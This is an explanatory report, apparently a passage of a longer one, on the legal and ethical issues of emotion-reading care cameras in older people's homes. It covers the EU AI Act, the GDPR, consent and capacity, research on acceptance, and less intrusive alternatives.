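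The Commission published its draft high-risk guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Changes to the draft could affect borderline cases, but they are unlikely to take the living-room camera out of the high-risk category, because the Act itself lists emotion recognition as high-risk.

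### Which rules apply now

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties for emotion recognition were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

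If the maker lawfully sells even one unit of a camera before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. A camera designed for municipal home-care services would have to meet that deadline, but one designed for private agencies might never have to comply.

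This exemption could discourage improvements. If the camera often labels older people's neutral faces sad or angry, as the AffectNet models in Wang's audit did, retraining its model would help the people it watches. But if retraining counts as a significant change to the design, the maker would have to meet all the high-risk duties, so it might leave the faulty model in place.

The exemption might also affect the duty to inform people. Under its wording, "this Regulation", not just the high-risk chapter, applies to older high-risk systems only after a significant change. For private users, the only exception is the list of banned practices, which applies regardless. An agency with an older camera could therefore argue that it doesn't have to tell anyone about the camera. A court might well reject that argument, because accepting it would defeat much of the purpose of the duty, which the Commission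 treats as applying from August 2026.

### Telling people about the camera

An organisation that uses emotion recognition must inform everyone exposed to it by the time the exposure begins. In the living room, this includes the woman, her carer, a neighbour who drops in and a visiting grandchild.

The notice must be clear and accessible, but the Commission does not prescribe a method, and the form may depend on who is being watched and for how long. *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, allows text, an icon, speech or a combination, adapted to groups such as older people. For a woman with poor eyesight, a spoken explanation would be more useful than a paragraph in the agency's contract. A small sign by the door could inform visitors.

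The duty does not apply to people who use a system for purely personal purposes, so it matters who is responsible for the camera.

| Arrangement | Who must inform the people filmed under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The agency installs the camera and uses the messages | The agency |
| The daughter buys the camera and only she gets the messages | Nobody |
| The daughter buys the camera and shares the messages with the agency | Unclear |

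Whether the agency is a deployer in the shared arrangement depends on whether it has authority over the camera. According to the Commission, authority means taking responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, and doesn't require technical control. An agency that asked the daughter to install the camera and chose the alert threshold would look like a deployer, while one that only received an occasional forwarded message might not.

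The disclosure rules are stricter for a talking robot than for a silent camera. The maker of an AI system that interacts with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies even when a private person buys the robot, and the maker has to consider the needs of older users. A camera that only collects data does not count as interacting. If the daughter bought both for her mother, the law would require the robot's maker to design it to make clear that it was AI, but would not require anyone to tell her mother that the camera was reading her face.

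Even when the duty applies, the AI Act only requires the agency to disclose that emotion recognition is in use, not to explain why. Giving notice does not make the camera lawful or mean that the person has consented. Rules on purpose and consent come from data protection law.

### A carer in the picture

The woman's living room is also the carer's workplace for part of each morning. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace under the AI Act* quotes the ban, which covers selling or using AI to infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". Systems intended for medical or safety reasons are exempt.

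The Commission seems to read the ban as protecting workers but not other people in their workplace. Its draft guidelines classify emotion-recognition software used on call-centre customers as high-risk but not prohibited, although a call centre is a workplace. Taken literally, the ban might also cover the woman herself whenever a carer was working in her home, and every resident of a care home.

The carer, however, is a worker. If the software labels the emotion on every face in view, it will label hers too. An agency that received those labels would have a record of its employee's emotions, and the ban targets that kind of monitoring. The maker could argue that it designed the camera for clients, but that would help the agency less, because the ban covers using a system as well as selling it.

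The case is harder if only the daughter receives the readings. The Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity from deployers' duties, but the daughter may be employing the carer herself, and managing an employee is not obviously a personal activity. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) stress that applying the bans requires a case-by-case assessment.

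The exceptions offer the agency little help. It would struggle to argue that the camera is there for safety, to protect the woman from an angry or impatient carer, because the camera's purpose is to report a client's mood to her family. The agency would also be judging an employee with software that may mistake concentration for disgust. Protecting the carer's own health would also be an odd reason to put a camera in somebody else's living room.

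The simplest solution is to switch the camera off during visits, with a shutter that the carer can see. Software could instead learn to recognise the woman's face and ignore everyone else's, but this creates a new problem under data protection law.

### When a mood reading is sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies alongside the AI Act. Video of an identifiable person is personal data, so the agency and the camera's maker need a legal basis for processing it. They need a further justification to process certain sensitive kinds of data, including biometric and health data.

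The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, as the Commission notes in its draft. Under the GDPR, the data must allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. Facial data become sensitive on this ground only when someone processes them to uniquely identify a person.

| What the software does | Biometric data under the AI Act | Sensitive biometric data under the GDPR |
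|---|---|---|
| Labels any face in view | Yes | No |
| Recognises the woman's face, then labels it | Yes | Yes |
| Infers mood from the content of typed text | No | No |

To recognise the woman, the software would also have to measure the carer's face and check that it didn't match. A feature meant to protect the carer would therefore process her biometric data.

Mood readings may also be health data, which the GDPR defines as personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. A single smile reveals almost nothing about health, but months of low-mood readings that an agency uses to plan care probably count. In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that data can be sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them. A maker that tells customers its camera catches depression early will struggle to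 argue to regulators that it handles no health data.

The most obvious justification for processing health data is explicit consent. The woman would have to state clearly that she agrees to that specific use, and she could withdraw her agreement at any time. Failing to object to a camera on the shelf would not be enough. The next section covers whether she is able to agree and how free she is to refuse her family.

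The GDPR also allows some processing for health or social care by professionals with a duty of confidentiality. An agency might rely on this for its own care planning, depending on national law. Sending the same reading to the daughter would be much harder to justify on this basis, because she isn't one of those professionals.

Personal data must also be accurate, and people can ask for corrections. If the woman told the agency that she had not been sad on Tuesday, the agency would have little evidence to contradict her. It could keep a record that the software had labelled her sad, but should not present the label as a fact about her feelings.

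The GDPR does not apply to individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes. The Court of Justice interprets this exemption narrowly. In 2014 it ruled that a Czech man's home security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed the street. A camera that films only the living room is closer to household use, but the daughter would be filming another adult in that adult's own home, and someone who works there. The exemption doesn't cover the company that processes the video on its servers, or an agency that uses the messages.

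A camera that analyses everything on the device and reports only to the daughter carries the fewest legal duties and best keeps the video away from companies. But under this arrangement, either law protects the woman little if she wants to keep her mood from her daughter. She would have to rely on national privacy law or unplug the camera.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no general federal law on emotion recognition. Illinois has the strictest state biometric law, passed in 2008, which requires companies to get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for 1,000 dollars for a negligent violation, or 5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Texas also regulates face geometry but leaves enforcement to its attorney general. These laws may not cover a camera that reads expressions without recognising anyone. In 2024, a federal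 appeals court ruled in a case against Meta that the Illinois law applies only to face data that can identify a person.

Several states, including Texas, Illinois and Minnesota, also have laws on cameras in nursing-home rooms. These generally let residents or their representatives install a camera if any roommate consents. Legislators wrote them mainly to address abuse and neglect. They cover who may record a room but include little about what software may infer from the recording. They also don't apply to private homes, so they wouldn't help the woman in the living room.

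China's rules on facial recognition took effect in June 2025. When a company relies on consent to process facial information, the person must give that consent separately and voluntarily, with full knowledge of the use. The information should normally stay on the device. But these rules define facial recognition as establishing who someone is, so they may not cover a camera or robot that only reads expressions. China's general privacy law, which treats biometric and health information as sensitive, would still apply to a company or community centre using such a device, but it exempts individuals handling data for personal or family affairs.

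The AI Act is therefore unusual in regulating the inference of emotion even when the software has no idea who the person is.

### Too loose or too strict

Critics who find the EU's rules too loose can point out that a care agency may not read its carer's emotions, even briefly, but may read the client's all day if it meets the conditions. The Act says it bans emotion recognition at work partly because of the imbalance of power between employers and workers. An older person who depends on an agency to wash and dress her may find it at least as hard to object as an employee would, and she still lives in the monitored home after the carer's shift ends.

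The Commission's doubts about the science strengthen this criticism. If expressions don't reliably show feelings, documentation and human oversight won't change that. On this view, the EU should ban mood reports about dependent people or require makers to show that the reports match what people say they feel. The Act doesn't explicitly require that comparison, and makers who sell early enough can avoid the high-risk duties.

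The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age fills only a small part of this gap, because it applies only when a practice distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might apply if a company used signs of loneliness to push an older customer into ruinous purchases. It would not normally apply to an inaccurate mood report that worried a family.

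The opposite complaint is that the high-risk class is too broad. It covers both a watch that privately tells its owner she seems sad and a police camera that flags people as aggressive, even though the watch's mistakes are easy to ignore and the camera's could get someone arrested. A tool that describes faces to a blind person would probably be high-risk too, although Microsoft kept emotion inference available for accessibility tools when it withdrew the feature from general sale. Small companies may decide that such products aren't worth the cost of compliance. In the Digital Omnibus, EU legislators accepted that late standards had made the burden heavier than expected.

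Strict rules could also steer companies towards products with less oversight. A company can sell a product that counts smiles without claiming to detect happiness, or switch from reading faces to analysing typed messages. Either change might be an improvement, but the company would avoid the duty to disclose how well the product works for older people.

The complaint about breadth is persuasive for the smartwatch, whose owner chose to wear it and can take it off. It is much weaker for the camera, because the person being watched may not have chosen it, and it reports on her to an agency that decides how much care she gets. This difference has little effect on how the Act classifies emotion readers. The Act exempts purely personal use from the duty to inform, but the exemption depends on who operates the system, so it covers a daughter watching her mother as fully as a woman checking her own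 watch.

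## Who consents to a face-reading camera at home

European law does not require a daughter who uses a camera privately to tell her mother that it reads her face. The law largely leaves the two of them to settle whether the mother agrees, even though she will live with a camera that her daughter is buying.

### A camera for worried children

The Singapore company Hello Ello launched a home camera, ELLO's Vision One, in Singapore and Malaysia on 8 June 2026. According to the launch release, *Hello Ello launches with AI care camera* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), its core users are people in their 40s to 60s who care for parents in their 80s and 90s. They pay 89 Singapore dollars for the camera and 29.90 a month for the family plan. The app alerts them within 60 seconds to falls, fainting, wandering, smoke and signs of distress, and sends a summary of the parent's day each evening. They can also watch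 live video or type questions such as "Has Mum been up today?"

The carer also sets up the camera. In a February interview, Ageless Online's *Giving caregivers peace of mind* (2026), the founder Ivan Mun says the carer answers questions about the home's layout and the household's daily life. He advises against putting cameras in bedrooms but leaves the decision to the buyer. Neither the release nor the interview mentions a step at which the parent agrees.

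The ELLO release does not explain what counts as distress or how the camera detects it. The software might use the face, but it could also use posture, a cry for help or a break in routine, so ELLO may not read emotions at all. By contrast, Invidyo's *Smart AI Monitoring for Families & Care Providers* describes distress detection that listens for words such as "help" in English and Spanish, and for screaming or whimpering. A parent might accept an alert for screaming but refuse one for a sad face, and she can't make that choice if she is told only that the camera detects "distress".

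The alerts Mun listed in February did not include distress. A parent who agreed to those alerts would not have agreed to distress detection, but her camera would look the same after Mun added the feature. Mun also plans to add behavioural monitoring, which would show families when a parent is becoming less active.

Hello Ello promises not to sell users' data, share it with advertisers or use what happens in the home to train other AI models. Only invited relatives and carers can see the alerts and summaries. These promises cover a parent's privacy from outsiders, but they don't help a mother who wants to keep a bad afternoon from her son.

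Older people may soon get the camera through a charity as well as through their children. DANAMIC's *Care or Surveillance?* (2026) reports that Hello Ello and Singapore's Caregiving Welfare Association signed a memorandum in November to explore using it in the association's services, after a three-month pilot in selected households. Carers in the pilot said their previous system often gave false alarms they could not check. ELLO sends a short video clip with each alert, which spares the carer an unnecessary trip but shows more of the parent's life.

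### Twenty-nine people in Bologna

In *I Don't Want to Become a Number*, Mujirishvili, Fedosov and colleagues (2024) asked older people about video monitoring. Thirty-two people in Bologna tried a prototype, and the researchers analysed data from 29. Thirteen of the 29 were aged 65 to 87, and all but one lived alone. Four lived in sheltered housing and the rest in private homes. The other 16 participants worked at a centre for assistive technology, as occupational therapists, psychologists, educators, technologists or managers. The study had no group of relatives, so it can't show where families and residents disagree.

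Participants saw themselves live on a large screen through four privacy filters. The first blurred the person, the second reduced them to coarse pixels, the third replaced them with a computer-drawn figure and the fourth removed them from the picture. They moved about, sat down and used the phone. When they leaned over as if falling, the software dropped the filter and showed the unfiltered image. They commented aloud as they went, then answered interview questions. Each session lasted 45 to 90 minutes.

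| | Older adults | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Main obstacles | Cost, needing a camera in every room, explaining it to visitors, less human contact | Privacy, poor internet connections, awkward room layouts |
| Most wanted additions | Video or audio contact with family and carers, an off switch | Heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs |

Only one of the 13 older people rejected the system, although the staff had expected privacy concerns to deter them. Maria, aged 87, said she would like "more doctors, not cameras". Most of the others accepted it on conditions, such as keeping it out of some rooms or having time to get used to the idea. Viola did not want care to become cold and mathematical. Two people thought the privacy filters were stronger than they needed.

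A member of staff also pointed out that filters can't make someone anonymous if she lives alone, because everyone knows who the figure on the screen is.

The people who gave favourable answers had used the system for less than an afternoon. An organisation with its own assistive technology team had recruited them. Some participants said they would need to live with the system for longer before deciding. They were also judging a system that detected falls, and none of them agreed to let software report their mood.

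### One signature and 2.6 million pictures

Ginevra, aged 86, liked the Bologna system because she would not have to do anything. That convenience makes consent difficult. Someone who wears a wristband decides every morning whether to put it on, but the living-room camera takes about 2.6 million pictures of Ginevra a year without any decision from her. After a few weeks she may have forgotten the camera, so the fact that she has not withdrawn her consent does not show that she still agrees.

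Consenting once, with no renewal, is reasonable for a device that does one predictable thing, such as a smoke detector. Emotion reading is less predictable, because a woman who agrees to it in May can't know what her face will show in November. By then she may be grieving, or she may have quarrelled with the daughter who receives the messages.

She also can't tell what will set off a message. *Falls Detection and Prevention Systems in Home Care for Older Adults*, a 2021 review, recommends at least telling people which situations are likely to start a video recording. That is easy to explain when the trigger is a fall. She could be told that the living-room camera sends a message when software labels enough frames "sad", but she would still have no way of knowing when she is close to the threshold.

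Consent therefore needs to be renewed. The family could ask the older person again after the first week and the first month, and whenever the software gains a feature, someone new starts receiving messages, or she falls ill or loses someone close to her. They should ask about fall detection, video and mood reading separately, so that she can keep the first and drop the others.

She also needs an easy way to say no between those conversations. A technologist in Bologna suggested a slider over the lens, because people can see for themselves that it blocks the view. But if closing it sends "Camera offline" to the daughter's phone, the woman has to explain herself every time she wants an hour of privacy. A better design would let her pause the mood reports without telling anyone, while a separate fall sensor stayed on. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2022) surveyed 825 people in the United States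 and concluded in *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* that designers of monitoring technology need to give users this kind of control.

### Declining capacity

Singapore's Mental Capacity Act, like the similar English law, presumes that adults can make their own decisions unless there is evidence otherwise. The test is whether a person can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a woman with mild dementia may be able to decide about a camera that calls her daughter if she falls, but unable to weigh up software that estimates her mood from her face and is often wrong.

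Even people without dementia may find the second decision hard. *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises an article by Steven Blum, who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with an AI device that listens to the home. The device picks up coughs, toilet flushes and parts of private conversations. Blum asked for his father's consent, but the article questions whether someone of that age can fully understand what he is agreeing to. Age alone is a poor reason for doubt, since many 40-year-olds would struggle too. It would be more useful to ask the father to explain in his own words who hears what, and to ask him again a week later.

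When someone can't make the decision, a relative or legal representative may be able to give proxy consent, depending on national law. The representative should base the decision on what the person would have wanted and on the person's interests. This is harder when a relative giving consent is also the customer and receives the camera's messages. *It Is Always on Your Mind*, a 2013 interview study of a mobile falls detector, found that carers wanted reassurance from the device, but that it could leave older people feeling more vulnerable and that they had less privacy. A daughter can sincerely believe that a camera is for her mother's benefit when much of the benefit is her own peace of mind. A nurse or a second relative who does not receive the messages could help check her reasoning.

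The carer may also control the recording. *Acceptance and Privacy Perceptions Toward Video-based Active and Assisted Living Technologies*, a 2023 review, describes a study in which nine people with dementia wore a camera for three to seven days while family carers decided when it was worn and when it recorded. The carers found it convenient but thought it reduced privacy and increased dependency.

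People in the early stages of dementia can avoid some of this by deciding in advance. A woman could write down that she accepts fall alerts for as long as she lives at home but never wants her mood reported, or that her son but not her daughter may receive the reports.

A person who can't legally consent can still show willingness, which is called assent, or refuse. She may show that she objects by turning the camera to the wall, hanging a cloth over it or repeatedly asking who is watching. A serious risk of falling might justify keeping a fall sensor despite her objections, though preferably a different kind from the one she objects to. A report on her mood is very unlikely to be important enough to justify overriding her objections.

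The camera maker eufy advises families differently in *How to monitor elderly parent at home*. It notes that a parent with dementia may agree to a camera one day and be upset by it the next, and suggests that the focus then usually shifts from explicit consent to causing as little distress as possible. Avoiding distress is sensible, but it can't replace assent, because a camera the parent never notices causes no distress, whether or not they agreed to it.

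### Relatives, helpers and visitors

Elena, a 73-year-old in the Bologna study, thought she would find a camera hard to accept but might do so if it let her stay in her own home. This can be a free choice, because people often give up some privacy for something they value more. But a person might also agree under pressure, for example if a son says the alternative is a nursing home, and the consent form would read the same in both cases.

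If something less intrusive, such as door sensors, would settle the son's worry about falls or wandering and he still insists on the camera, safety is probably not his only reason. It also helps if someone other than the buyer asks the parent for consent while the buyer is out of the room. Agreeing to the camera doesn't settle who should see the results. *A review of older adults' acceptance of health monitoring tools* (2026) cites research in which some older adults did not want to share their health data with relatives or care professionals.

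Hello Ello's release mentions parents who live with a helper. Mun recommends one camera that covers the living room, front door and bedroom entrance, and another for the dining area or kitchen. A helper does much of her work in those rooms and may live in the home. If the family employs her, she could lose her job for refusing the cameras. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 48 studies and lists consent from carers as well as residents among the issues to settle before monitoring starts.

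Visitors have even less say. Fiona, a 74-year-old in Bologna, thought people might not want visitors to know about the system because of the stigma. Keeping it secret would spare her some embarrassment, but her friends would not know they were on camera. Elena wanted the system to show neighbours and carers in one colour and strangers in another, which might help protect her from fraud. The software would then need to store something about the neighbours' appearance, whether or not they had agreed.

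Switching the camera off during visits would protect other people, but it would then read the woman's face only when she is alone. She probably smiles less at those times, so the summary might make her life look sadder than it is.

### What older people accept

Most research on older people's attitudes to cameras is about falls and safety. The three studies below are not directly comparable, but they show how little is known about attitudes to emotion reading.

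| Study | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian study in the 2023 review | 25 people aged 65 or over who had fallen | Fall-detecting camera, shown in a six-minute film | 96% wholly or partly favourable; 48% would use it |
| Mujirishvili and colleagues | 13 people aged 65 or over | Fall-detecting camera with privacy filters, tried in person | One rejected it; most others accepted it on conditions |
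| Yi and colleagues | 506 Chinese adults, eight of them over 60 | Emotion-reading care devices, described in a short text | 86.6% would try one |

People can approve of a face-reading camera without wanting to use one. In the Canadian study, half of the people who at least partly liked the idea did not want the camera for themselves unless they were left to live alone or their health got worse.

*Barriers and Facilitators to Older Adults' Acceptance*, a 2024 review, reports less acceptance than the Bologna study. Privacy was the main barrier, and in several studies older adults accepted motion sensors or microphones at home but unanimously rejected cameras. The filters may explain part of the difference. Francesca, aged 72, rejected ordinary cameras at home but would accept a filtered one in the kitchen or living room. Participants in *Attitudes and perspectives of older adults on technologies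 for assessing frailty*, a 2021 focus-group study, also found cameras more acceptable with limits on where they were, how long they ran and whom they monitored.

In *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices*, Yi, Song and colleagues (2026) asked about emotion reading, but 93 per cent of their respondents were 45 or younger, and so mostly decades away from needing it. Twenty-two described themselves as older adults aged 60 or above, although only eight gave an age over 60. Seventeen of the 22 were answering as family carers, so some may have described the relative they care for instead of themselves.

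These younger respondents still worried about misuse of emotional data, preferred wearable sensors to cameras, and wanted a person involved rather than a fully automatic response. Family carers, the most likely buyers of such a device, were more enthusiastic than prospective users on several questions, although the researchers did not test whether the differences were significant.

Some older people want technology that responds to their feelings, like the man who asked for a more sympathetic robot. But he might well want a robot that answers him without wanting a camera that reports to his daughter.

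### Independence and being read

The best argument for monitoring is that it lets people stay at home. Chiara, a 69-year-old in the Bologna study, had fallen at home and feared being found dead there if something happened to her. Fiona thought that knowing somebody could step in would make her more independent. Mun built ELLO after his 73-year-old aunt, who lived independently, collapsed at home in 2023 and he arrived too late to help. KFF Health News' *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera* adds that most people prefer to live at home and that doing so can cost far less than institutional care.

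This argument is strong for falls, because someone lying on the floor needs help quickly and nearly always wants it. It is much weaker for emotion. A sad afternoon is rarely an emergency, and the woman can usually phone her daughter herself if she wants company. Mood reports could also reduce her independence. If the software keeps misreading her resting face as sad, her family may conclude after two months of "Sad today" reports that she isn't coping alone and start looking at care homes.

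The reply to the independence argument is that people behave differently when they are watched. Mujirishvili and colleagues warn that video monitoring can significantly affect how older people behave at home, and cite earlier research on how they protect their privacy from cameras and robots. A woman can get dressed before she enters a room with an ordinary camera, but if the camera reads emotion, she has to hide her feelings too. She might go to the bathroom to cry, or smile at the camera so that her daughter doesn't worry.

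If the woman remembers the camera, she may change her expressions and make the readings less accurate, but if she forgets it, her expressions are natural and her agreement is out of date. The conflict is not always this sharp, because people can get used to a camera without forgetting what it does. None of these studies measured how people behave after months of emotion reading at home, which a maker would need to know to get both good data and real consent.

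Monitoring can change relatives' behaviour too. KFF Health News describes a son who visited less after a fall detector was in place. Gabriela, aged 73, feared that people with cameras would feel abandoned, but Antonella, aged 69, thought she would feel more connected because someone was watching over her. Each could be right about herself, since a daughter might call because of a message from the system, or might read "Happy today" and decide not to call.

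### What each protection hides

**Processing on the device** keeps the video away from the maker's servers and from anyone who might intercept it on the way. ELLO users can store footage on a memory card, but Mun said in February that the AI engine runs in the cloud, so storing footage on the card does not mean the camera analyses it. Even if the camera did, the daughter would still receive the label. Replacing an uncompressed colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels with one of seven labels reduces the data from about 150 kilobytes to three bits, but the label may be the part the woman most wants to keep private.

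**Keeping only the labels** goes further, because nobody can look at her clothes, untidy kitchen or visitors afterwards. But a year of labels can still reveal a lot, such as whether she is low on the anniversary of her husband's death or after her son's visits. Deleting the pictures also makes mistakes harder to catch. Carers in the ELLO pilot had this problem before they had video clips. She could correct a wrong label herself if the system showed it to her before sending it to anyone else.

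**Keeping only landmarks** removes skin, hair and background but preserves movement. Wang's simple classifier needed only that movement to recognise most expressions on older faces, so landmarks may reveal more than labels do. A company that kept them could analyse them years later for signs of pain, Parkinson's disease or dementia, even though the woman never agreed to that analysis.

Blurring often protects people from other viewers but not from the software. In Bologna, the program analysed the clear picture and then filtered what appeared on the screen. An emotion reader that worked this way could show a blurred woman with the word "sad" beside her. The fall-detecting camera that GearBrain describes blurs its footage for the company's professional monitors but lets authorised users see it clearly, which suits someone who worries about strangers more than about her family. The older people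 in Bologna ranked blurring and pixelation lowest, because they could still recognise themselves, and preferred the computer-drawn figure. Some doubted the filter that removed the person altogether, and Ginevra asked how she could know it was working if the screen showed nothing.

Thermal cameras record heat. At low resolution they show a warm shape, enough to tell whether someone is in a chair or on the floor but not whether she is frowning. Mun plans to offer thermal or radar sensors for bedrooms and bathrooms. Radar does not capture a picture of the face either, but Kadem and colleagues describe systems that use it to measure breathing and heartbeat. A maker could try to infer stress from those signals, so it should still have to ask permission to do so.

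**Depth cameras** record how far away each surface is. Kadem and colleagues report that depth images alone can be enough to recognise activities without showing what a person looks like. A coarse image of a whole room does hide a person's appearance, but at close range a depth sensor can capture the shape of a face in enough detail for a phone to recognise its owner.

The 2026 review of health monitoring tools describes the same trade-off. Cameras that detect only shadows, outlines and large movements feel less intrusive, but they can miss signs that depend on a particular movement or expression. A sensor that hides the face can't read emotion from it, so if the software can still label the woman's emotions, the protection exposes her supposed feelings even if it hides everything else.

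### Asking, wearing and sensing movement

Asking is usually the least intrusive way to find out how somebody feels. In *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (Bautista-Salinas, Roca González and colleagues, 2019), a phone app prompted four people aged 55 to 67 to rate how happy and how active they felt, each from 0 to 4, five times a day for about two weeks. The participants averaged between 3.5 and 5.3 answers a day and did not find the study intrusive. None had symptoms of a mental disorder, and people with depression or dementia might answer less often or less reliably.

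Each question is also a new request for consent. A woman who doesn't want to share her mood can ignore the question or say that she is fine. That answer may be untrue, but her privacy includes deciding what to tell her family.

The same participants wore a wristband that measured pulse, skin temperature, movement and sweating. The researchers trained software to predict each person's mood from these signals. Accuracy reached 90 per cent for one person, but in that test the training and testing data included readings from the same days, and even from around the same answers. When the software was tested on a day left out of its training, accuracy fell below 40 per cent. Guessing among the three or four possible moods would be right 25 to 33 per cent of the time. Four people are too few to judge wearables in general, but in this study the two questions were far more useful than the wristband.

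Wearables have one advantage over cameras: people can take them off. Kadem and colleagues report that people with dementia may forget, remove or resist them, and treat this as a problem of compliance. That is right when the person has forgotten, but she may instead be refusing in the only way she still can. A carer should at least consider that before putting the device back on.

Motion and door sensors aren't designed to measure feelings. Age UK's *Home Care Monitoring* describes a service that uses small sensors, without cameras or microphones, to learn a person's routine and detect missed meals, reduced movement or disturbed sleep. The charity also offers a sensor that measures a room's temperature and environment. According to Age UK's *FAQ*, it can send relatives a weekly summary. These sensors still reveal private habits, such as how often someone gets up at night. They also make mistakes.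 KFF Health News mentions motion sensors that mistook a dog for the father they were monitoring.

For a family worried about low mood, a change in routine is a vague clue. Someone may stay in bed because she is depressed, has a cold or is enjoying a book. This vagueness is useful because people are unlikely to mistake "The kitchen door hasn't opened today" for knowledge of how she feels. In Hefei, where Xinhua reports that most of the people with door sensors are 80 or older, an alert leads a relative or community worker to get in touch. The older person can then choose whether to say how she is.
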